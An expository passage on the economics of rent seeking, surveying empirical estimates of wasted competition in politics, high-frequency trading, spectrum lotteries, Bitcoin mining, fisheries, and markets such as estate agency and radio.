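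Angelopoulos, Philippopoulos and Vassilatos (2009), in *The social cost of rent seeking in Europe*, inferred spending on rent seeking from a model of the whole economy in which people divide their working hours between production and the pursuit of transfers, subsidies and tax breaks. Each person's share of these favours equals their share of the total time spent seeking them. The more time everyone spends seeking favours, the more tax revenue goes to favours instead of public services. Nobody records these hours, so the economists chose parameter values that reproduced average tax rates, hours of work and other euro-area data from 1980 to 2003.

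Angelopoulos and colleagues estimated that people spent about 12 per cent of their working time on rent seeking and obtained 18 per cent of tax revenue, or 7 per cent of GDP, this way. The share of GDP ranged from essentially zero in Ireland and the Netherlands to 10 per cent in Germany and 16 per cent in Greece. A literal zero is hard to believe for any country. The model covers only favours from the public budget, not protection through regulation or tariffs. Its results also depend on its assumptions. When Angelopoulos and colleagues assumed that public investment does not raise private output, the estimated time spent on rent seeking fell from 12 to 8 per cent.

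Some indirect evidence supports the model. It reproduces most of the observed fluctuation in working hours over the business cycle, and a version without rent seeking does not. Its estimates for individual countries also tend to be higher where an independent index rates institutions as worse. But both patterns could have other causes, and neither shows that people spent 12 per cent of their working time on rent seeking.

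Angelopoulos and colleagues say that the 7 per cent is a social cost only if dissipation is complete. Their model in effect assumes this, because people move into rent seeking until an hour of it pays the same as an hour of work after tax. The time they spend is therefore worth as much, at take-home pay, as the favours they win. Society also loses the tax on the wages they would have earned, so the lost time, valued at pre-tax wages, comes to nearly 10 per cent of GDP.

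The estimates compare as follows.

| Estimate | Share of national output | What the figure includes | Share of the prize spent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harberger, US manufacturing | 0.1% | Lost trades only | Not counted |
| Posner, from Harberger's inputs | 3.4% | Lost trades and monopoly profits | 100%, by assumption |
| Posner, US regulated industries | 1.7% | Lost trades and monopoly profits | 100%, by assumption |
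| Krueger, India, 1964 | 7.3% | Rents from several kinds of control | 100%, if people compete |
| Krueger, Turkey, 1968 | 15% | Rents from import licences | 100%, if people compete |
| Mohammad and Whalley, India, 1980–81 | 30–45% | Rents from controls in four kinds of market | 100%, by assumption |
| Angelopoulos and colleagues, euro area | 7% | Favours from the public budget | 100% at take-home pay, by construction |

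Ignacio del Rosal has surveyed this literature twice, in *The Empirical Measurement of Rent-Seeking Costs* (2011) and *Empirical Evidence on Rent-Seeking Costs* (2019). The later survey concludes that economists should not assume complete dissipation without further explanation, because the few papers that examine the question find it far from complete. One of them, on American lotteries for mobile-phone licences, put applicants' spending at about 38 per cent of the prize. The larger figures in the table are therefore better read as upper limits on what rivals spend than as measurements of it.

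### The Tullock paradox

Visible political spending suggests a much lower ratio still. In 1972 Tullock asked why there was so little money in American politics. Campaigns then cost about $200 million, while government spending and regulation affected hundreds of billions of dollars.

*Why Is There So Little Money in U.S. Politics?* (Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder, 2002) found the same gap between political contributions and the value of the policies at stake three decades later. Candidates and parties raised about $3 billion for the 2000 elections, and the federal government spent $2 trillion that year. Crop producers and processors contributed $3.3 million and received $22.1 billion in loans and price supports. The sugar industry contributed $192,000 in 1985 and kept a programme that later transferred $1.1 billion a year from consumers to the industry.

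Some of these comparisons exaggerate the prize. Defence firms donated $13.2 million in 2000, and the government bought $134 billion of goods and services from defence contractors. Most of the $134 billion paid for labour and materials, so it was not rent. But even if rent made up just 1 per cent of the contracts, it would be about a hundred times the donations.

Lobbying is a better measure than donations because it is aimed directly at policy. *Lobbying firms took in a record $5 billion in 2025* (Sullivan and Ngo, 2026) puts federal lobbying spending in the United States at $5.08 billion for 2025, up 11 per cent after inflation. Bloomberg Government's *Annual Top Lobbying Firms Report Reveals $5.3 Billion Industry Spending in 2025* gives a slightly higher figure. An exact total is hard to calculate because lobbying firms and the companies that lobby both file reports (Washington Examiner,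 *The New Golden Age of lobbying*). By either figure, disclosed lobbying spending is less than 0.02 per cent of American output.

### Explanations for the missing money

Legal limits do little to explain why political donations are so small. American companies, unions and associations donate through political action committees (PACs). In the 2000 election, a PAC could give a candidate up to $10,000, but Ansolabehere and colleagues found that the average gift was $1,700 and only 4 per cent of gifts were at or near the limit.

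Fear of losing money cannot explain the gap either. Cornes and Hartley show that if contestants give a gain half the weight of an equal loss, total spending in a large contest falls by half. Contestants who would otherwise together spend the full value of the prize would still spend half of it, but the sugar industry's donations were a few thousandths of 1 per cent of what it received over five years.

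**Limited entry.** Favours might be cheap because politicians compete for money from a small number of donors. Some models assume this and predict high returns for donors. Ansolabehere and colleagues reply that such returns should attract new donors, yet 40 per cent of the 500 largest American companies had no PAC. This is a strong objection for donations, since almost any company can set up a PAC. It is weaker for lobbying that depends on personal connections, which a newcomer can't buy as quickly.

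**Donations as consumption.** Ansolabehere and colleagues think most donors give for much the same reasons that people give to charity. Individuals supplied about $2.4 billion of the $3 billion raised for the 2000 elections, in gifts that averaged around $115, too small for donors to expect a subsidy in return. Even top executives at 12 large corporations gave only about 0.05 per cent of their pay to politics, close to the share of national income spent on campaigns. Presidential campaign spending has also stayed at roughly the same share of national income since 1912, although the government has grown enormously.

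If donations buy policy, they should change how legislators vote. Ansolabehere and colleagues reviewed nearly 40 earlier articles, in which three out of four estimates showed either no significant effect or an effect in the wrong direction. They then analysed how often members of the House of Representatives voted with the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby. In a simple comparison, an extra $60,000 from corporate PACs moved a member's score by at most 2 points out of 100, while a change of party moved it by more than 30. The effect of money disappeared when they followed the same legislators over time.

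This explains most small donations well, but not the money from organised interests. Ansolabehere and colleagues acknowledge that business PACs usually behave like investors and give more to committee chairs and likely winners. Thomas Stratmann estimated that without the sugar industry's money, its 1985 subsidy would have lost by 203 votes to 210 instead of winning by 267 to 146. Money could also matter outside floor votes, since a company may care more about a clause that a committee drafts or a rule that an agency writes. The pleasure of taking part in politics also doesn't explain why shareholders pay for lobbying.

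**Free riding.** When a favour benefits a whole group, each member would like the others to pay for it. Hillman and Ursprung describe a contest between two groups over a benefit that every member of the winning group enjoys in full. If each member of one group values winning at v1 and each member of the other at v2, total spending is

v1v2/(v1 + v2)

The number of members does not appear in the formula. Suppose 1,000 sugar growers compete with 1,000 sweet makers over a price rule, and each of the 2,000 stands to gain 100. The winning side gains 100,000, but the two sides together spend only 50, or 0.05 per cent of the prize, because each member weighs extra spending against their own gain of 100 and ignores the gains to the other 999. If each group could act as one, the two groups would spend 50,000 in total.

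Free riding can therefore produce ratios as small as those in Tullock's paradox. It also suggests why rent seeking may have been more intense in the countries Krueger studied. As Econlib notes, a tariff helps every firm in an industry, so each firm spends too little on getting it, whereas an import licence goes to one firm, which keeps the gain. Free riding is a weaker explanation when there are few beneficiaries or when they can punish members who don't pay. For example, a defence contract goes to one company, so each contender has a strong reason to compete for it.

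Much of the spending on rent seeking may never appear as lobbying. Krueger observed that firms seldom specialise in rent seeking and usually do it as part of an ordinary business. Posner added that most of the spending goes into failed attempts, which attract little notice. Governments also have little reason to collect better data, since the politicians who create rents often benefit from them.

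Contest spending equal to 2 per cent of American output would be about $600 billion a year today, more than a hundred times what rivals disclose as federal lobbying. Undisclosed lobbying is unlikely to account for such a large gap. But much of the waste in Posner's regulated industries took other forms, such as the airlines' extra service, and small lobbying budgets are not evidence against that kind of waste.

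Rents may also be small because politicians have to disguise them. In an example of Tullock's that Hillman and Ursprung retell, a city that cannot openly overpay its bus drivers runs nearly empty buses to create more jobs for them. Suppose the extra routes cost taxpayers 50 and make the drivers better off by 10. The drivers would spend at most 10 to get the routes, but another 40 goes on labour, fuel and vehicles the city does not need. That 40 is outside harm, h, in the loss identity. Charles Rowley also argues, in his introduction to Tullock's *The Rent-Seeking Society* (2005), that a small lobbying industry can accompany very wasteful policies.

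American evidence may also be a poor guide to other political systems. Hillman and Ursprung argue that voters and a free press force rent seekers in rich democracies to work in groups and disguise their efforts, which keeps spending down. In an autocracy, a ruler can openly give a privilege to one person. Individuals then compete for prizes they would not have to share, and contest theory predicts that they will spend a much larger fraction of each prize's value trying to win it.

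## Trading races, licence lotteries and cryptocurrency: contests with a measurable prize

A few contests leave better records than a whole economy does. Stock exchanges log every attempt to trade, the US government counted the applications it received for mobile-phone licences, and anyone can calculate what Bitcoin pays its miners.

### Races between high-speed traders

Market makers post many of the standing offers on a stock exchange. These firms offer both to buy and to sell a share, and earn the gap between the two prices, called the spread. Suppose a market maker offers to sell shares in a London company at 1,000 pence. The price of a related contract in Chicago then jumps, which implies that the shares are now worth 1,003 pence. The market maker sends a message to cancel its offer, and at the same moment other firms send orders to buy at 1,000. The exchange handles messages one at a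 time, in order of arrival. If the cancellation arrives first, nobody trades, but if a buy order does, its sender gains 3 pence a share at the market maker's expense.

In latency arbitrage, firms race to trade on public news, so the winner needs a faster connection rather than better judgement. Even if every firm had the same equipment and saw the news at the same instant, the exchange would process one message first. Firms have therefore paid for microwave links between cities, transoceanic cables, specialised hardware and space beside the exchanges' computers. Market makers widen their spreads to cover the money they expect to lose in these races, which raises investors' trading costs.

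Ordinary market data include trades and offers but not failed attempts, so researchers could not see who had lost a race. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the High-Frequency Trading "Arms Race"*, used the London Stock Exchange's complete message logs, which Britain's financial regulator had requested. The logs held about 2.2 billion messages from 43 trading days in 2015, including the replies sent to firms that were too late. They counted an event as a race only if at least two participants went for the same offer within a fraction of a millisecond, and at least one succeeded and one failed.

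The average share in the FTSE 100, the index of Britain's largest listed companies, had 537 races a day, about one a minute. The winner most often led by 5 to 10 millionths of a second. Races made up about 22 per cent of trading volume in these shares. The average race was worth only about £2, and roughly a fifth of races lost money. Six firms won 82 per cent of all races.

Race profits came to 0.42 basis points (hundredths of 1 per cent) of all trading, or 0.53 basis points of the trading outside races. On the second measure, races cost an investor about £50 for every £1 million of shares traded. Aquilina and colleagues estimate that the races are worth about £60 million a year in Britain and about $5 billion a year in stock markets worldwide. Their worldwide range is $2.3 billion to $8.4 billion, depending mainly on how close together two messages must be to count as a race. The worldwide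 estimate is rough because it applies London's rate to countries such as the United States, where the same shares trade on many more exchanges, and it leaves out futures, bonds and currencies.

The $5 billion is the size of the prize, and the value destroyed in competing for it could be much smaller. The message logs don't record what firms spent on links, hardware and staff. In contest theory, equal rivals would spend nearly the whole prize, but the dominance of six firms suggests that these rivals are unequal, which lowers spending. Aquilina and colleagues describe the races as a source of large profits for a few firms. Some of the spending is also a transfer. An exchange that charges high fees for space beside its computers collects part of the prize, much as the treasury did when it auctioned the ferry licence.

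Useful by-products are probably small too, since few people make better decisions because a price adjusted millionths of a second sooner. But even if traders wasted the entire $5 billion they compete for, the loss would be less than 0.01 per cent of world output.

### Competing on price instead of speed

Eric Budish had already proposed a remedy in 2015, with Peter Cramton and John Shim. In a frequent batch auction, the exchange collects orders for a short interval, say a tenth of a second, and then executes them together at a single price. A lead of 10 millionths of a second would matter only if the news broke in the last 10 millionths of a second before the auction, or about one time in 10,000. The rest of the time, the market maker could cancel its offer before the auction. If it didn't, the firms that wanted its shares would have to outbid one another, which would push the price up towards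 1,003 pence, and the market maker would keep the gain.

Aquilina and colleagues predict that ending the races would cut investors' trading costs by about 17 per cent. They get this figure by dividing the tax of 0.53 basis points by the average spread that investors pay outside races, a little over 3 basis points. The prediction assumes that market makers would pass on all their savings. Other definitions of a race give reductions of 7 to 42 per cent.

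Some exchanges have tried short delays instead. In 2015 the Canadian exchange TSX Alpha began delaying most incoming orders by one to three milliseconds, but let market makers avoid the delay. Haoming Chen, Sean Foley and colleagues found in *The Value of a Millisecond* that market makers on Alpha gained while trading conditions across the Canadian market got worse. The delay gave market makers a new speed advantage over ordinary investors. When an investor split a large order between exchanges, market makers could see the first part arrive elsewhere and withdraw their offers on Alpha before the rest got through.

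Rain provides a cleaner test because heavy rain between Chicago and New York disrupts the microwave links, and the fastest firms temporarily lose their lead. Andriy Shkilko and Konstantin Sokolov found in *Every Cloud Has a Silver Lining* that trading costs fell at those times. This supports the view that speed advantages are costly to investors, although it doesn't test batch auctions directly.

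### The mobile-phone licence lotteries

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) licenses the use of radio frequencies in the United States. For decades it chose between rival applicants at hearings, where each applicant argued that it would best serve the public interest. In the 1980s the FCC had more than 1,400 mobile-phone licences to award, too many for hearings, and Congress refused to let it sell them. The FCC held lotteries instead, most of them between 1984 and 1989.

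Each citizen could enter the lottery for a given market once, and applicants had to show that they could finance and build a telephone network. Hazlett (1998), in *Assigning Property Rights to Radio Spectrum Users*, describes "application mills" that prepared the engineering plans and financial documents for thousands of supposed telephone companies. New America's *The Art of Spectrum Lobbying* (2007) reports that the entrants included dentists, lawyers and accountants, many of them in partnerships that entered hundreds of lotteries. New America counts more than 320,000 entries, and Hazlett puts the number at nearly 400,000.

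Hazlett estimates that applicants spent between $500 million and $1 billion, or $1,250 to $2,500 for each of the 400,000 applications. He adds that the Treasury lost several times the total spent by giving the licences away. The estimates come from his earlier work with Robert Michaels, which is also the source of the dissipation ratio of about 38 per cent in del Rosal's survey. Coggins (1992), in *Rent Dissipation and the Social Cost of Price Policy*, reports that Hazlett and Michaels found dissipation to be "often far from complete", even in a favourable setting.

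Almost anyone could enter such a lottery, so in theory entrants should together have spent nearly as much as the licence was worth. New America reports that the winner of the Cape Cod licence sold it ten months later for $41.5 million. At $2,500 per entry, it would have taken 16,600 entries to spend that much, while the average licence drew about 280. Cape Cod may have drawn far more than the average, but the gap is very large. Many people had probably never heard of the lotteries, and those who had could not know how much mobile licences would soon be worth.

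Applicants' spending produced almost nothing useful, so the by-product, b, was close to zero. The FCC drew winners at random, so careful applications did not help it choose competent operators, and many winners sold their licences to telephone companies. The lotteries also delayed service, because the FCC had to process the applications and buyers then had to negotiate with the winners. Kwerel and Strack (2001), in *Auctioning Spectrum Rights*, note that one winner could hold out for a high price when a company needed licences in many neighbouring areas. The delay harmed customers, who had no part in the contest, so it counts as outside harm, h.

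### From lotteries to auctions

Public anger at the lottery winners' windfalls helped persuade Congress to authorise auctions in 1993. The first, in July 1994, sold ten paging licences for $617 million after 47 rounds of bidding over five days. *Radio Spectrum and the Disruptive Clarity of Ronald Coase* (Hazlett, Porter and Smith, 2011) reports that the FCC had held 73 auctions and sold 27,484 licences for $52.6 billion by the end of 2008.

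Kwerel and Strack point out that these payments were transfers to the government. If companies had competed for these licences by lottery and spent 38 per cent of the licences' value doing so, they would have used up about $20 billion. Using a different rule of thumb, Hazlett and colleagues estimated that auctions averted about $17 billion in losses. Auctions were also faster. The FCC reported average times of 720 days for a hearing, 412 for a lottery and 233 for an auction.

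Economic theory predicts that companies cannot recover what they bid for licences by raising prices, because the most profitable price is the same whatever the licence cost. Opponents of the auctions had feared that customers would be charged more. Kwerel (2000), in *Spectrum Auctions Do Not Raise the Price of Wireless Services*, tested the prediction with data from the 30 largest American mobile markets, where the original holders had got their licences free and many had later sold them.

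| Fall in the average price of 160 minutes of calls | Licences that changed hands | Markets without a sale |
|---|---|---|
| Three years before the sale to three years after | 12% | 10% |
| One year before to one year after | 5% | 8% |

Buyers did not consistently raise prices relative to other markets. Kwerel, an FCC economist, called the analysis preliminary, and it does not adjust for other differences between markets. But the result fits the view that auction payments come out of the licence holders' profits.

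Some auction winners bid more than they could pay and went bankrupt, so the government collected less than the announced totals. Congress also exempted broadcasters from the auctions. Hazlett argues that politicians preferred to hand out broadcasting licences for free because this gave them informal influence over programmes.

New America estimates that between 1993 and 2007 the government gave away up to $480 billion of rights to use the airwaves, more than 90 per cent of the value of all the rights it assigned. Companies got these rights in less visible ways, such as lobbying to widen what an existing licence allowed. The figure comes from a campaigning paper and depends on how one values rights that nobody sold, but it suggests that companies moved much of the contest outside the auctions.

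### Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin is a digital currency with no central record-keeper. Instead, "miners" compete to add the next block of transactions to a shared record, and one succeeds about every ten minutes. Their computers make random guesses until one passes a mathematical test. The winner receives new bitcoins (3.125 per block since April 2024) and small fees from users. Each guess has the same chance of winning, so a miner with 1 per cent of the computing power wins about 1 per cent of the blocks.

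More computing power doesn't produce more blocks, because about every two weeks the software adjusts the difficulty of the test to keep the average time between blocks at ten minutes. If all miners doubled their computing power, each would earn the same number of coins as before and the network would process no more transactions.

At 144 blocks a day, bitcoin miners compete for a prize of about 164,000 new coins a year. The price was around $100,000 for much of 2025, so the coins were worth about $16.4 billion. Fees added only about 1 per cent.

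Miners' spending is harder to estimate. In late 2025 the network made about a billion trillion guesses a second. If the average machine uses 20 joules per trillion guesses, the network draws 20 gigawatts, or 175 terawatt-hours a year. Miners in a 2025 survey by the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance paid a median of $45 per megawatt-hour, which implies an annual electricity bill of about $7.9 billion. The machines needed to make that many guesses would cost roughly $15 billion, so replacing them every four years adds just under $4 billion a year.

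The total is nearly $12 billion, which gives a dissipation ratio of about 70 per cent. Including staff, buildings and interest would raise both figures. The ratio also changes quickly with the price of bitcoin. At $70,000, the same spending would equal the whole prize. Miners with old machines or expensive power would then switch off, and the mining difficulty would fall until the rest could make a profit again. Because anyone with cheap power can enter, the ratio should stay high on average.

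Unlike the lottery applications, this spending buys security that users need. Anyone who controlled more than half of the computing power could reverse recent payments and spend the same coins twice. An attacker has to outspend the miners, so higher spending by miners makes an attack more expensive. This security counts towards b. If users valued it at more than $12 billion a year, mining would create more value than it consumed, before counting pollution from the power stations.

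Users may not get good value. Budish's 2018 paper *The Economic Limits of Bitcoin and the Blockchain* argues that this kind of security is expensive because miners' income has to stay high relative to what an attacker could gain. If the possible theft becomes ten times larger, the network has to keep paying miners ten times as much. A bank can protect larger sums without its costs rising in proportion, partly because thieves face prison. The amount of security also depends on the price of bitcoin and a fixed schedule of rewards, so it may not match what users would choose to buy.

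Ethereum, the second-largest cryptocurrency network, replaced mining in September 2022. It now randomly selects the computers that add blocks, with odds proportional to the coins their owners deposit, and owners who cheat can lose their deposits. The network's electricity use fell by more than 99.9 per cent. Compared with this alternative, most of the power that Bitcoin uses looks like waste. Bitcoin's supporters reply that deposits give too much control to the largest holders, and that mining provides a kind of security that deposits cannot. Bitcoin's present system could not work without mining, so the spending is not all waste when compared with having no mining at all.

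### Trading bots on Ethereum's secondary networks

Ethereum can handle only a limited number of transactions, so much of its trading has moved to cheaper secondary networks such as Base, Optimism and Arbitrum. Automated exchanges on these networks often have slightly different prices for the same pair of currencies. Bots compete to buy at the lower price and sell at the higher one, with hardly any human involvement in individual trades.

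A bot usually can't tell in advance whether an opportunity will still exist when its transaction runs. Because each attempt costs very little, it can send a stream of transactions that check the prices and trade only if there is a profit. Ozan Solmaz, Lioba Heimbach and colleagues measured this activity in *Optimistic MEV in Ethereum Layer 2s*, a 2025 paper. In the first three months of that year, these speculative transactions accounted for more than half of all computation on Base and Optimism, but less than a quarter of the fees. On Arbitrum, they took up 7 per cent of computation. Most of the computation they used went on searching for opportunities.

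These figures measure a share of computing capacity, not a share of the bots' trading profits, so they don't give a dissipation ratio. The fees are also partly a transfer to whoever runs the network. The resources lost are the computing itself and the capacity that other users can't use or that operators have to build for the bots. The second loss falls on people outside the contest, so the total loss can be larger than the fees. Successful trades do some good by bringing prices on different exchanges into line, but dozens of failed attempts at the same trade add nothing to that benefit.

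In April 2025, Arbitrum tried to replace the race with an auction. It had processed transactions in order of arrival, which rewarded speed, as on a stock exchange. Under the new system, Timeboost, bidders compete for one minute's use of a "fast lane" that gives the winner's transactions a head start of a fifth of a second. Most of the proceeds go to the organisation that governs the network, so the bids are a transfer.

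Johnnatan Messias and Christof Ferreira Torres examined about 151,000 of these auctions in *The Express Lane to Spam and Centralization* and found that two bidders won more than 90 per cent of them. Revenue fell as competition weakened, and about 22 per cent of the transactions sent through the fast lane still failed. Auctioning a head start brings in money, but the winner can still send speculative transactions at very little cost.

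## Open fisheries and free entry

Competition can destroy value even when nobody is trying to beat a rival. A boat that joins a crowded fishing ground leaves fewer fish for the others, just as a trading bot takes up network capacity that others could use. Each new boat's owner considers only their own costs and earnings, and the loss comes from too many boats joining.

### A fishing ground without an owner

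Gordon (1954) argued in *The Economic Theory of a Common-Property Resource* that most of what people call overfishing happens because the sea's natural resources "yield no economic rent". Good farmland earns a rent because its owner can keep other farmers out. Nobody owns a fish until it is caught, so boats keep joining the fishery as long as a boat earns more than it costs.

Suppose a bay holds 1,000 tonnes of fish when nobody fishes there. Each boat catches 1 per cent of the stock a year, and in the long run each boat lowers the stock by 10 tonnes, so with n boats, each lands 10 − 0.1n tonnes a year. A tonne sells for 1, and a boat and its crew cost 2 a year.

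| | Sole owner | Open entry |
|---|---|---|
| Boats | 40 | 80 |
| Fish left in the bay (tonnes) | 600 | 200 |
| Catch per boat (tonnes) | 6 | 2 |
| Value of total catch | 240 | 160 |
| Total cost | 80 | 160 |
| Rent | 160 | 0 |

A sole owner would stop at 40 boats. A 41st would land 5.9 tonnes, 3.9 more than it needs to cover its cost, but it would reduce the catch of the other 40 boats by 0.1 tonnes each, or 4 tonnes in total. Under open entry, the 41st boat's owner keeps the 3.9 and the other crews bear the loss of 4. Owners keep adding boats until the average catch only just covers the cost of a boat, which happens at 80 boats.

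The missing rent of 160 consists of two equal losses. The 40 extra boats cost 80, so d, the share of the prize that rivals spend, is 50 per cent. The catch is also worth 80 less, because the stock has shrunk to a third of what a sole owner would keep. This second loss is part of h because it is damage to a shared resource.

Subsidies can make the loss larger than the prize. If the government pays half the cost of each boat, 90 boats will fish the bay. They will land 90 tonnes at a full cost equal to 180 tonnes of fish, so the fishery will use up 90 tonnes' worth more than it produces, and taxpayers will cover the difference. Similar problems can arise wherever newcomers can freely take a resource, whether they are plants sharing soil or future claimants racing for resources in space.

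### The sunken billions

In *The Sunken Billions Revisited* (2017), the World Bank estimated this loss for all the world's sea fisheries, which it treated as one large fishery. In its model, the fish stock grows each year by an amount that depends on its size, and boats remove the catch. The catch is proportional to fishing effort and to the stock raised to the power 0.71, so halving the stock cuts the catch from a given effort by only 39 per cent. The catch falls less than the stock because many fish gather in schools that boats can still find. Costs rise in line with effort. The average price is proportional to the stock raised to the power 0.22, because a healthier stock contains more large fish and more of the valuable species.

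The World Bank fitted the model to 2012 data and looked for the level of effort that would give the highest net benefit year after year.

| | 2012 | Best sustainable level |
|---|---|---|
| Fishing effort (2012 = 100) | 100 | 56 |
| Fish stock (million tonnes) | 215 | 579 |
| Catch (million tonnes) | 79.7 | 89.7 |
| Average price per kilogram | $1.26 | $1.57 |
| Revenue | $100.4 billion | $140.6 billion |
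| Cost | $97.4 billion | $54.3 billion |
| Net benefit | $3.0 billion | $86.3 billion |

The difference in net benefit is $83.3 billion a year, or about 97 per cent of what the fisheries could have earned. Lower fishing costs make up 52 per cent of it. The other 48 per cent would come from a larger stock, 33 per cent through better prices and 15 per cent through bigger catches. Excess spending and damage to the stock account for about equal shares of the loss, as they do in the imaginary bay.

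The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from $49.7 billion to $104.9 billion. It allows for errors in the data but not for the possibility that a single-fishery model is wrong. The estimate depends most on the largest catch the oceans can sustain and hardly at all on current profits. This helps because few fishing nations systematically collect figures on costs and earnings.

An earlier study estimated the 2004 loss at about $50 billion. The World Bank's *Giving Oceans a Break Could Generate US$83 Billion in Additional Benefits* (2017) revises that to $88 billion, after improving the model and data and adjusting for inflation. The 2012 loss was not statistically different from the revised 2004 figure, so there is no clear sign that the problem had eased. The size of the revision also suggests that any single estimate should be treated with caution.

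The $83 billion figure compares actual fisheries with near-perfectly coordinated ones. The model leaves out the cost of managing fisheries and enforcing the rules, so a feasible reform would gain less. Stocks would also take about 30 years to reach the best level if the world cut fishing effort by 5 per cent a year for ten years.

Fishing nations lost nearly all of this prize, but the $83 billion was only about 0.1 per cent of world output in 2012.

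### From catch limits to catch shares

A limit on the total catch can protect the fish without preserving the rent. Suppose the government closes the bay each year once boats have landed 240 tonnes. The stock stays at 600 tonnes, so the damage to it disappears. But a boat's share now depends on how fast it can fish, and boats keep arriving until 120 of them land 2 tonnes each. They catch in four months what 40 boats would catch in a year. Rivals now spend the whole rent of 160 on the 80 extra boats.

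Real crews behave in much the same way. Birkenbach, Kaczan and Smith describe in *Slowing the race to fish* how crews invest too much in vessels to catch fish before their competitors do and before the season closes. By the early 1990s, the season for Alaskan halibut had shrunk to a few openings of about 24 hours each. Crews had to go out whatever the weather, and processors froze most of the fish because it all arrived at once.

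Catch shares give each holder the right to a fixed part of the total catch, and holders can usually sell or lease that right. A crew with a right to 6 tonnes can take its time, because nobody else can legally catch those fish. After Alaska's halibut fishery switched to individual quotas in 1995, its season lasted about eight months.

One fishery could be a special case, so *Catch shares slow the race to fish* (Birkenbach et al., 2017) matched each of 39 American fisheries that adopted catch shares with a similar fishery that did not, and compared the two before and after the change. It found strong evidence that catch shares lengthen seasons, with some exceptions. Kaczan noted that crews who catch several species may rush to land the less valuable ones to leave more time for the rest. Season length is also only an indirect measure of waste, since it doesn't show how much crews saved on boats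 and fuel.

Catch shares are controversial partly because they eliminate jobs. If the bay's fleet shrinks from 120 boats to 40, two-thirds of the crews have to find other work. In a remote port with few other employers, the real saving would be less than 160. The World Bank expects displaced fishers and boat owners to bear most of the cost of smaller fleets.

The other common objection is about who receives the quotas. With 40 boats, the right to land the bay's 240 tonnes is worth 160 a year. Governments have often given such rights away in proportion to past catches. In Alaska, the halibut quotas went to people who had owned or leased boats, and hired crew members got none. Anyone who wants to start fishing then has to buy a quota from somebody who got it free. That payment is a transfer, so it is a question of fairness rather than waste. But free allocation can also create waste, because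 owners who expect it have a reason to fish harder beforehand to raise their recorded catch. Auctioning the quotas, as with the radio licences, would avoid this, though existing owners would then have to pay to do what they used to do free.

### When a new firm takes its rivals' customers

Firms can crowd a market much as boats crowd a bay. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, worked out when this happens. They considered identical firms that each pay a set-up cost to enter a market and then sell the same product. If N firms are in the market, one more changes total surplus by approximately

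W′(N) = π + N × (P − c′) × dq/dN

Here π is the new firm's profit, P is the price, c′ is the cost of producing one more unit, and dq/dN is the change in each existing firm's output when another firm enters. This change is usually negative because the newcomer takes some of its rivals' customers, which Mankiw and Whinston call the business-stealing effect. Each lost sale was worth P − c′ more than it cost to supply, but the newcomer ignores that loss.

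Firms enter until each firm's profit falls to zero. If the price is still above marginal cost at that point, and entry has reduced each firm's sales, then adding a firm lowers total welfare, so the last firms to enter destroyed value. If the price equals marginal cost, or if newcomers take no sales from existing firms, free entry leads to the number of firms that maximizes total welfare.

The excess can be large. In two of Mankiw and Whinston's examples, seven firms enter when the best number is three, and 26 enter when the best number is eight. The losses are only 7.8 and 3.8 per cent of the surplus that would be available without set-up costs or monopoly pricing. The extra firms duplicate set-up costs, but they also lower prices, which benefits customers.

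When firms collude to fix the price, customers get no such benefit. New firms enter until set-up costs have used up the cartel's profits, and the loss approaches 50 per cent of that surplus as the set-up cost per firm becomes small.

These results have exceptions. Because firms come in whole numbers, a market can end up with one firm too few. Galera, Rodríguez-Tejedo and Molero also show in *Free Entry and Welfare with Different Firms* that entry can be too low under the same conditions when firms are not identical.

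### Estate agents with a fixed commission

American estate agents have long resembled the cartel case. They typically charge 6 per cent of the sale price, so an agent earns $30,000 on a $500,000 house and $6,000 on a $100,000 flat, although the amount of work differs much less. When land becomes more expensive, agents earn more per sale, and more people become agents.

In *Can Free Entry be Inefficient?*, Hsieh and Moretti (2003) tested this by comparing cities. Where land prices rose, a larger share of people worked as real estate agents and each sold fewer houses per hour, while their real wages did not change. In *The Tragedy of the Commission*, Hsieh gives the example of Boston, where the average house price rose from $100,000 to $200,000 between 1980 and 1990 and sales per agent fell from 6 houses a year to 3.3. In Minneapolis, prices stayed at about $100,000 and sales per agent fell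 only from 7 to 6.6. At a 6 per cent commission, the average agent's sales in 1990 brought in $39,600 in both cities.

If nobody new had become an agent in Boston, the higher commissions would have been a transfer from sellers to existing agents. Autor (2016), in *Applied Competitive Analysis*, explains how entry turns that transfer into a loss. The newcomers give up other work to share the same commissions, and no more houses are sold. Sellers don't gain either, because agents don't compete by cutting their rates. Instead, agents spend much of their time looking for clients, using methods that Hsieh lists as cold calls, door-to-door visits, notepads with the agent's picture and free pumpkins.

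Using Athens, Georgia, as the benchmark, Hsieh estimated the waste at $8.2 billion in 1990, about half of the $16 billion agents earned. The loss was probably a much larger share of the rent, since the extra commissions left agents in expensive cities no better paid.

Hsieh and Moretti could not completely rule out that agents in expensive cities give better service. They found that buyers there spend only slightly longer searching and that houses sell sooner, so sales do not seem to take much more work. But a quick sale could itself be a sign of good service.

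*The Costs of Free Entry* (Barwick and Pathak, 2015) found instead that the entry of real estate agents in Greater Boston from 1998 to 2007 lowered the average quality of service. It used a model of agents' careers to predict that halving commissions would reduce the number of agents by 40 per cent, increase the number of houses the average agent sells by 73 per cent, and save society 23 per cent of the industry's revenue. Such a cut has become more plausible since 2023, when a jury decided that the agents' trade association and large brokerages had conspired to keep commissions high (Autor, 2025, *Applied competitive analysis continued*).

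### Radio stations and the value of variety

Serving one more listener costs a radio station nothing, but running another station is expensive. If a new station draws most of its audience from existing ones, much of that expense is wasted. Berry and Waldfogel (1999), in *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, estimated that free entry in American cities cost stations and advertisers 45 per cent of the industry's revenue. There were about four times as many stations as would have been best for those two groups.

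Listeners pay nothing, so these figures give their enjoyment no weight. A new station may offer something that no other station does, but it cannot charge listeners for the benefit. Mankiw and Whinston show that this variety effect works against business stealing and can lead to too few firms. Berry and Waldfogel calculated that the actual number of stations would be right if extra listening were worth about three times as much to listeners as to advertisers. According to the working-paper version of *Free Entry and Social Inefficiency in Radio Broadcasting*, advertisers paid 4.5 cents per listener-hour, so listeners would have to value an hour at about 14 cents.

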